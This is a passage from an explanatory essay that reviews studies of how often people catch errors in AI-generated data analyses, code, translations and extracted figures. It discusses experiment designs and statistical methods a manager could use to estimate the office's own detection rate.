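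Mental models still matter. The reviewer who checks only the hard half catches 75% of errors in hard steps and none in easy ones, whoever the author is. The overall detection rate falls from 60% to 37.5% only because the errors are in different places. A label experiment can't detect this loss, because all the participants review the same work, with errors in the same places. If reviewers treat AI work exactly as they treat human work, the label will have no effect in the experiment, and those reviewers will keep checking only the hard half. In the eye-tracking study, 20 of the 32 participants said they had judged the labelled code by the same criteria as the rest.

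Label experiments can underrate reviewers who have learned where AI systems go wrong. When human-written code is falsely labelled as AI-generated, these reviewers would look for typical AI errors and do badly, even though they could do very well on real AI work.

Reviewers need to know where a particular system's errors tend to be, and being told that an analysis is AI-generated doesn't give them that knowledge. Suppose 70% of the errors are in the easy half of the steps, and reviewers catch 75% of the errors in the steps they check. A reviewer who checks only the hard half catches 22.5% of all the errors, while one who knows the pattern and checks only the easy half catches 52.5%.

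## Detection rates measured on AI-generated work

Few experiments have counted how many errors people catch in AI-generated work. The one most similar to a manager's review is small. In *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, Virk and Liu (2025) asked ten marketing and sales professionals with no professional experience in programming or data science to review eight analyses of 27 weeks of sales data from a hypothetical television company. A language model, Llama 3.1 70B, wrote and ran the code for each analysis and then explained its methods and results. Participants saw only the explanation, which the researchers had edited where necessary so that it described the code accurately.

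To encourage careful review, the researchers warned participants in every task that the AI often made mistakes, had them restate its methods in their own words, and offered a bonus to the three best reviewers. Even so, the ten participants found none of the flaws consistently, and every participant missed some of the serious ones.

One task was to estimate how much sales would rise if the company chose the best price between $800 and $1,200. The AI tested only $1,000, and five of the ten participants noticed. Although they worked in marketing or sales, most participants did not notice that an explanation of sudden sales peaks left out holidays. Nobody named a variable that the AI should have added to its sales forecast. As in several earlier studies, people noticed faulty steps more often than missing ones.

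Virk and Liu then recruited 18 more people and gave them new AI-written answers in two formats. When the explanation was split into clear steps, eight of nine people noticed the single price. When each step also listed two alternative methods, only four of nine did. With groups this small, a difference that large could easily be chance. On four of the eight tasks, the people who saw the alternatives found the most flaws, so the alternatives weren't simply a distraction.

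The study doesn't give an overall detection rate. The list of flaws came from the researchers and the participants, so nobody knows how many more there were. Participants also couldn't see the code, so they couldn't check it for errors such as wrong joins. The model dates from 2024, and a current one would probably test the whole price range. The results are therefore better evidence of how business users review an analysis than of which errors they would face today.

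### Silent defects in code

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) planted the errors themselves, so they knew how many there were. They gave 36 people with at least basic Python skills six short programming tasks to complete with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks and visibly failed a set of automatic checks in two others. In the remaining two, it passed the checks but contained a silent defect. Participants knew that the checks covered only basic functions.

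They fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects (39%). They recognised four more but failed to repair them, so they detected 32 in total (about 45%).

The share of defects fixed ranged from 8% on the hardest task to 75% on the easiest. The easiest task involved a billing program that ignored refunds instead of subtracting them, a mistake that a sales analysis could also contain. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge might not reveal the mistake. Testing a charge followed by an equal refund would reveal it, because the balance should be zero.

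In 65 of the 71 cases, participants went beyond the compulsory checks, but in 23 of those the extra work was generic, such as asking the agent to check its code. In 35 cases they produced evidence that exposed the defect, though in five of those they didn't realise what it meant. The most common failure was not testing the part of the program that was wrong, and more effort of the same kind would not have helped those participants much.

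The participants' confidence was a poor guide to whether they had caught the defect, so a manager would learn little by asking staff how sure they are. Participants rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 cases (79%) where they left a silent defect unfixed, and their average confidence was only slightly higher when they had fixed it. Time spent was a better guide. Participants averaged 10.8 minutes when they fixed the defect and 5.8 when they didn't, though some of the extra time presumably went on the repair itself.

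A visible failure may have made participants briefly more alert. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between, and those 11 cases came from only six people. When the silent defect came before the visible failure, participants fixed 39%. If their alertness had simply worn off, their rate should have fallen to about 39%, not 9%, so chance or harder tasks probably explain part of the drop.

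Feedback looks more promising. Participants fixed 28% of the silent defects in the first three tasks, then saw their results and fixed 51% in the next three. They did not check more often in the second round, but their checks were better targeted and they interpreted the findings better. Practice could account for some of the improvement.

### Judging one answer at a time

Participants in *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) had a much narrower job. The researchers showed 2,784 people tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports, each with a value that an AI had supposedly extracted, and asked whether the value was correct. The researchers had written the values themselves, imitating mistakes that language models had made on similar tables in an earlier project.

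People caught 82% of the values with wrong digits and 77% of those taken from the wrong year or the wrong category of emissions. They caught only 31% of the values that did not follow one of the definitions in the instructions.

The 82% contrasts with Anderson's spreadsheet experiment, in which only 32% of participants found a typing error in the data. Anderson's participants had to search a whole spreadsheet, whereas Beck and colleagues put one number next to its source. The way work is presented can make the same kind of error easier or harder for a reviewer to catch. An office could therefore have its AI system show the source beside each important figure.

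The 31% rate is more worrying for data analysis, because many errors there come from misapplying a definition, such as which customers count as active. But everyone saw the same ten tables, so each of these rates depends on very few examples. Hard definitions also caused false alarms. One value was correct, but recognising this required knowing about two ways of measuring emissions from electricity, and only 21% of people accepted it.

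Participants who had to enter the right value whenever they rejected one flagged fewer values, both wrong and right, than participants who only had to click "incorrect". In signal detection terms, the extra work seems to have raised their criterion. A firm that makes employees write a report on every suspected error may get fewer reports for the same reason.

In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman and Murali (2026) measured both detection and false alarms. They asked 86 Python programmers to judge assertions generated by a language model. An assertion states what must be true at some point in a program, for example that a total is never negative. The programmers accurately judged 49% of the incorrect assertions and 74% of the correct ones, with similar confidence in both cases.

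The programmers' detection rate of 49% is similar to the rates for people inspecting human-written code, but they also rejected 26% of the correct assertions, which gives a d′ of only about 0.6. A reviewer with a d′ of 2 and the same false alarm rate would have caught 91% of the incorrect assertions. Two groups of reviewers with the same detection rate can differ greatly in ability if their false alarm rates differ, and most of the human baselines don't include a false alarm rate.

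### Errors that AI systems made themselves

Studies that plant defects can't measure how many of an AI system's own mistakes people catch. One measurement comes from machine translation, where Volkart, Girletti and colleagues found that translation students corrected only about half of the errors in machine-translated text, whether they read the original or the translation first. As with the programmers, the students may have noticed some errors that they failed to repair.

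*Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (Luthra, Pandolfi and colleagues, 2026) examined natural errors in much longer work. One scientist and a team of Claude agents ran three sets of experiments at an X-ray facility, totalling more than 50 active hours. The agents operated the instrument, analysed the images and decided where to measure next. Language models later reviewed the complete message logs to identify each correction, who had made the error and who had caught it first.

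The scientist caught 15 of 77 agent errors (19%) in the first session, 12 of 137 (9%) in the second and 26 of 121 (21%) in the third. The agents caught the rest, including many of their own.

These percentages measure the scientist's share of the errors that somebody noticed, not a detection rate. They probably understate the scientist's ability, because an agent could correct an error before the scientist had a chance to see it. They also overstate the share of all agent errors that the scientist caught, because errors that nobody noticed cannot be identified from the logs. If the agents had made another 100 errors in the third session that nobody caught, the scientist's share would have been 12% instead of 21%. Many of the errors were also minor. In each session, between 32% and 41% of corrections changed only a mistaken belief and required no repair.

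The examples show more clearly than the percentages what a human reviewer can add. In one case, the scientist wanted the instrument to be able to move in steps as small as 0.01 mm, and the lead agent confirmed that the setting was in place. The scientist then noticed on a chart that the measurements still lay on a 0.05 mm grid, a problem that rereading the settings would not have revealed. Another agent found that the program had not applied the setting properly.

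When the question has no agreed answer, even experts may be unable to establish which analyses contain errors. In the expert review by Miao and colleagues, at least two of three experts approved 31 of the 40 agent analyses (78%), but agreement between pairs of experts averaged only 0.30 on Gwet's AC1, where 1 is perfect agreement. Since experts approved 69% of analyses on average, this score implies that two experts gave the same verdict about 60% of the time.

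Two people who each approved 69% of analyses at random would agree 57% of the time, and three such people would produce a majority for approval 77% of the time. Both figures are very close to the observed ones. If each expert had caught 84% of wrong analyses and flagged 16% of correct ones, with independent mistakes, two experts would have agreed about 73% of the time. These results don't establish that the experts were guessing, because 40 analyses are too few and the experts may have had different standards for a major error.

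The 22% of analyses that a majority rejected can't be assumed to be the flawed ones, because some of them may be sound and some of the approved analyses may be flawed. To measure a detection rate on AI-generated analyses, researchers would first need a better way to identify the errors, such as having experts inspect the code and discuss their disagreements.

### Reviewing with an AI's help

An employee might also use AI to help judge AI work. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected judgments from 416 people on 3,957 questions, such as whether a statement was true or a proposed plan was unsafe. Some people answered alone. Others chose from up to three answers generated by Claude Sonnet, or worked with Gemini, which divided the question into parts and filled in the answers it was confident about. The researchers combined three people's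 answers to each question.

On questions that Sonnet got wrong when answering by itself, people working alone answered 36.7% correctly, compared with 20.6% for people who saw Sonnet's candidates. For Gemini, the figures were 36.2% alone and 21.8% with help. On questions that the models got right, help raised people's accuracy by 7.3 percentage points for Sonnet and 11.5 for Gemini. Overall accuracy therefore changed little, from 62.5% alone to 61.7% with Sonnet and 64.5% with Gemini.

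The 36.7% measures how often people working alone could have corrected the model if asked before seeing its answer. It isn't a detection rate, because they never saw that answer. With help, people gave those correct answers about two-fifths less often. Sonnet sometimes listed the correct answer among its candidates but ranked a wrong one first. When this happened on one set of questions about deception, only 11% of people who chose a listed candidate chose the correct one, even though the candidates appeared in random order and without their rankings.

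The groups in this comparison may have differed, because the three conditions came from separate studies, with no record of random assignment. Despite this serious weakness, the result gives some reason to have reviewers commit to an answer before they see the AI's. For example, an employee could write down a rough estimate of northern sales, and which months should be highest, before opening the analysis.

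### Comparison with the human baselines

The results that come closest to a detection rate are these:

| Study | Reviewers | Work | Who made the errors | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virk and Liu | 10 business users | Marketing analyses | AI | 50% for one obvious flaw, 0% for some others |
| Dissanayake and colleagues | 36 programmers | Short Python functions | Researchers | 45% detected, 39% fixed |
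| Kaufman and Murali | 86 programmers | Assertions | AI | 49% detected |
| Beck and colleagues | 2,784 online workers | Single values from tables | Researchers | 31% to 82% detected |
| Volkart and colleagues | Translation students | Translations | AI | About 50% corrected |
| Luthra and colleagues | One scientist | X-ray experiments | AI | 9% to 21% of the errors anyone caught |

Whether people seem to catch fewer errors in AI work depends on the baseline used for comparison. Several of these figures are a little below the manager's 60%. However, Dissanayake and colleagues' programmers detected 45%, which is within the older range for people inspecting code alone (40% to 60%) and above the range that Panko gave in 2016 (20% to 40%).

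The human-only teams in Brodeur and colleagues' experiment found roughly 22% of the known errors in articles by human researchers. That is lower than most of the figures in the table, but it doesn't show that AI-generated work is easier to check, because those teams had a whole study to examine while Beck and colleagues' participants had only one number.

The choice of errors also affects detection rates more than authorship plausibly could. In a single experiment with the same reviewers and the same agent, detection varied by tens of percentage points from one defect to another. Dissanayake and colleagues could have produced an average near 60% or near 20% with the same AI, depending on which defects they chose. In two of the six studies, the researchers made the errors themselves, so those studies provide little evidence about the mix of errors an AI system would produce.

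The reviewers differ too. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, self-described advanced programmers fixed 57% of the silent defects and beginners fixed 17%. These figures are rough because there were only seven advanced programmers and six beginners, but the 40-point gap is much larger than the ten-point margin the manager cares about.

People in these studies missed many errors in AI work, even when they knew that the AI made mistakes, had little to review and had no other tasks. The studies don't show whether the same people would have caught more errors in human work.

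### An experiment that would isolate authorship

No published experiment seems to have had the same people check human and AI-generated data analyses for natural errors. The closest is probably the translation study by Li and Daems, in which the same students corrected human and AI-generated translations. The researchers had matched the errors in the two, so the study could not measure the effect of one making more errors, or worse ones, than the other.

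Other studies vary only some of the relevant factors. In *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025), people edited research abstracts written by humans and by AI. When they didn't know the source, they changed about 63 fewer characters in the AI abstracts than in the human ones. They may have overlooked problems in fluent text, or there may have been less to fix, and the number of changed characters doesn't show which. In 2019, Ferraresi, Bentivogli and their co-authors gave translation trainees the same English text, telling half that a person had translated it and half that a machine had. This design isolates the effect of the label but provides no information about the errors that people and machines actually make.

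A crossed design combines these approaches by varying the real author and the stated author separately. Researchers would give people and an AI system the same questions and the same data, and keep whatever errors they made. Half of the human analyses would carry a label saying that a person wrote them, and half would carry an AI label. The researchers would label the AI analyses in the same way and show each reviewer some of all four kinds. The detection rates might look like this invented example:

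| Real author | Labelled as human | Labelled as AI |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 60% | 57% |
| AI | 45% | 50% |

With accurate labels, as in an ordinary office, the detection rate would fall from 60% on human work to 50% on AI work. If all the work were labeled "human", the rate would fall by 15 points. The AI label raises the rate by 5 points on AI work but lowers it by 3 points on human work. This may be because the label leads reviewers to look for typical AI mistakes, which are less common in human work. An experiment that only changed the labels on human work would measure the 3-point drop, but not the 15-point drop or the 5-point gain.

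The researchers need an answer key that doesn't depend on the reviewers. They could use tasks with one correct result, as Aurigemma and Panko did, or pay experts to reconstruct each analysis from the raw data. The first method is cheaper but excludes open questions like those in Miao and colleagues' study. The experts may also miss some errors, and if they find human errors more easily than AI errors, the detection rate for AI work will look too high.

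Researchers comparing detection rates on human and AI analyses also have to decide how closely to match the analyses. If they select analyses with the same number and types of error, they remove the effect of a different error mix and measure only whether reviewers catch similar errors equally often. To predict what happens when a firm replaces an analyst with an AI system, they should match the questions and the data but keep the errors as they occurred. They can still compare detection rates within each type of error.

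Finally, the experiment should vary the base rate of errors and the time allowed for review. Two base rates and two time limits, combined with two real authors and two labels, give 16 conditions. Without this variation, the experiment could find no effect of authorship in a short session full of errors, and that result might not hold in an office where errors are rare and the reviewer is busy.

The cost probably explains why nobody has done this. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of δ between two rates near p, a study needs about this many chances to catch an error for each author:

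n = 2p(1 − p) × (1.96 + 0.84)² / δ²

If the detection rate p is 50% and the difference to be detected, δ, is ten percentage points, then n, the number of chances to catch an error, is about 390 per author. If half of the analyses contain one error each, that takes about 780 reviews per author. If only 5% do, it takes about 7,800 reviews, or 3,900 hours per author at half an hour each. Even these figures are too low, because the chances are not independent. Some reviewers are better than others, and some errors are easier to find. The analyses would also need to be numerous and varied, since 390 reviews of the same error would show only how easy that error is to find.

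A sensible compromise would be to run the full comparison of authors and labels at a high error rate, then a smaller test of how much detection changes when errors are rare. The results for the AI system would soon go out of date, but researchers could reuse the human analyses and answer keys to repeat the test with each new model.

### Measuring the rate in one office

The office can estimate for itself what share of this AI system's errors its staff catches. That estimate is enough for the manager, who doesn't need to know how much of any change in detection is due to authorship.

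A manager can measure the detection rate on AI analyses by planting errors in some of them before staff review them. If the manager plants 20 errors and staff find 12, the estimated detection rate is 60%, but with so few errors, the true rate for errors like these could plausibly be from 39% to 78%. Estimating the rate to within about ten points either way takes roughly 90 planted errors. Planting that many at two a week takes most of a year, and the AI system may well change in that time.

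The planted errors should resemble those the AI system makes, including the ones that staff usually miss. Errors from the review log are too easy on average, because staff have already caught them. Mistakes discovered in other ways, such as through a ledger mismatch or a customer complaint, are better examples. Someone must also keep a list of the planted errors and remove them before anyone uses the numbers. Even carefully chosen errors may differ from the real ones. The office should also count false alarms, which Litvak did not do in his test of AI reviewers.

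The other way uses the AI system's natural errors and needs two reviewers who work separately. Suppose employee A finds 12 errors in a batch of analyses, employee B finds 10, and 6 errors are on both lists. A found 6 of the 10 errors that B found, which suggests that A catches about 60% of all errors. If 12 errors are 60% of the total, the total is 20. Similarly, B found 6 of A's 12, so B's detection rate is about 50%. In general, if A finds a errors, B finds b, and m are on both lists, the estimated total is

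N = a × b / m

Together the two employees found 16 different errors (12 + 10 − 6), so about 4 remain. Biologists estimate the size of an animal population in much the same way, by marking the animals they catch and counting how many marked ones turn up in a second catch.

The estimate is sensitive to small changes in the overlap. It would be 24 with five shared errors instead of six, and about 17 with seven. It also assumes that B is as likely to find an error A missed as one A found. That assumption often fails, because some errors are easier to find than others and colleagues tend to know the same things.

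Suppose the batch also contains 20 errors that neither employee can see, perhaps because neither knows that a table includes a total row. Their lists stay the same, so the estimate is still 20 errors. But the real total is 40, so A's detection rate is 30%, not 60%, even though the office's own data seemed to confirm the manager's original assumption.

The estimate can be too low even when every error has some chance of being caught. If each employee has a 90% chance of catching each of 10 easy errors and a 10% chance of catching each of 30 hard ones, each will find 12 errors on average, and about 8.4 will be on both lists. The formula then gives about 17 errors, when there are actually 40.

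Other mistakes push the estimate up. If A reads only the code and B only the write-up, they will find different errors, and with so little overlap the formula will greatly overestimate the number of errors. Both should review the whole analysis. False alarms also raise the estimate. If three of A's 12 finds turn out to be correct work, and none of them was on B's list, removing them lowers the estimate from 20 to 15. The manager therefore needs to confirm every find before doing the calculation, and decide whether two differently worded comments describe the same error.

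An AI system could serve as the second reviewer. Shi, Christ and colleagues found a correlation of 0.41 between people's mistakes and a model's, compared with 0.60 between two models' mistakes. But at 0.41, a person and a model would tend to miss the same errors too, so the estimate would still be too low.

Planted errors can help reveal shared blind spots. If the manager plants 20 errors and A misses 8 while B misses 10, independent misses would overlap on about 4 errors. An overlap of 8 would mean that the two-reviewer estimate is too low for errors like these. The errors both missed also show what kind of knowledge a third reviewer should have. If most of them involve total rows or customer categories, the manager could ask the person who maintains the sales database to redo a few randomly chosen analyses from the raw data, without seeing the AI's version first.
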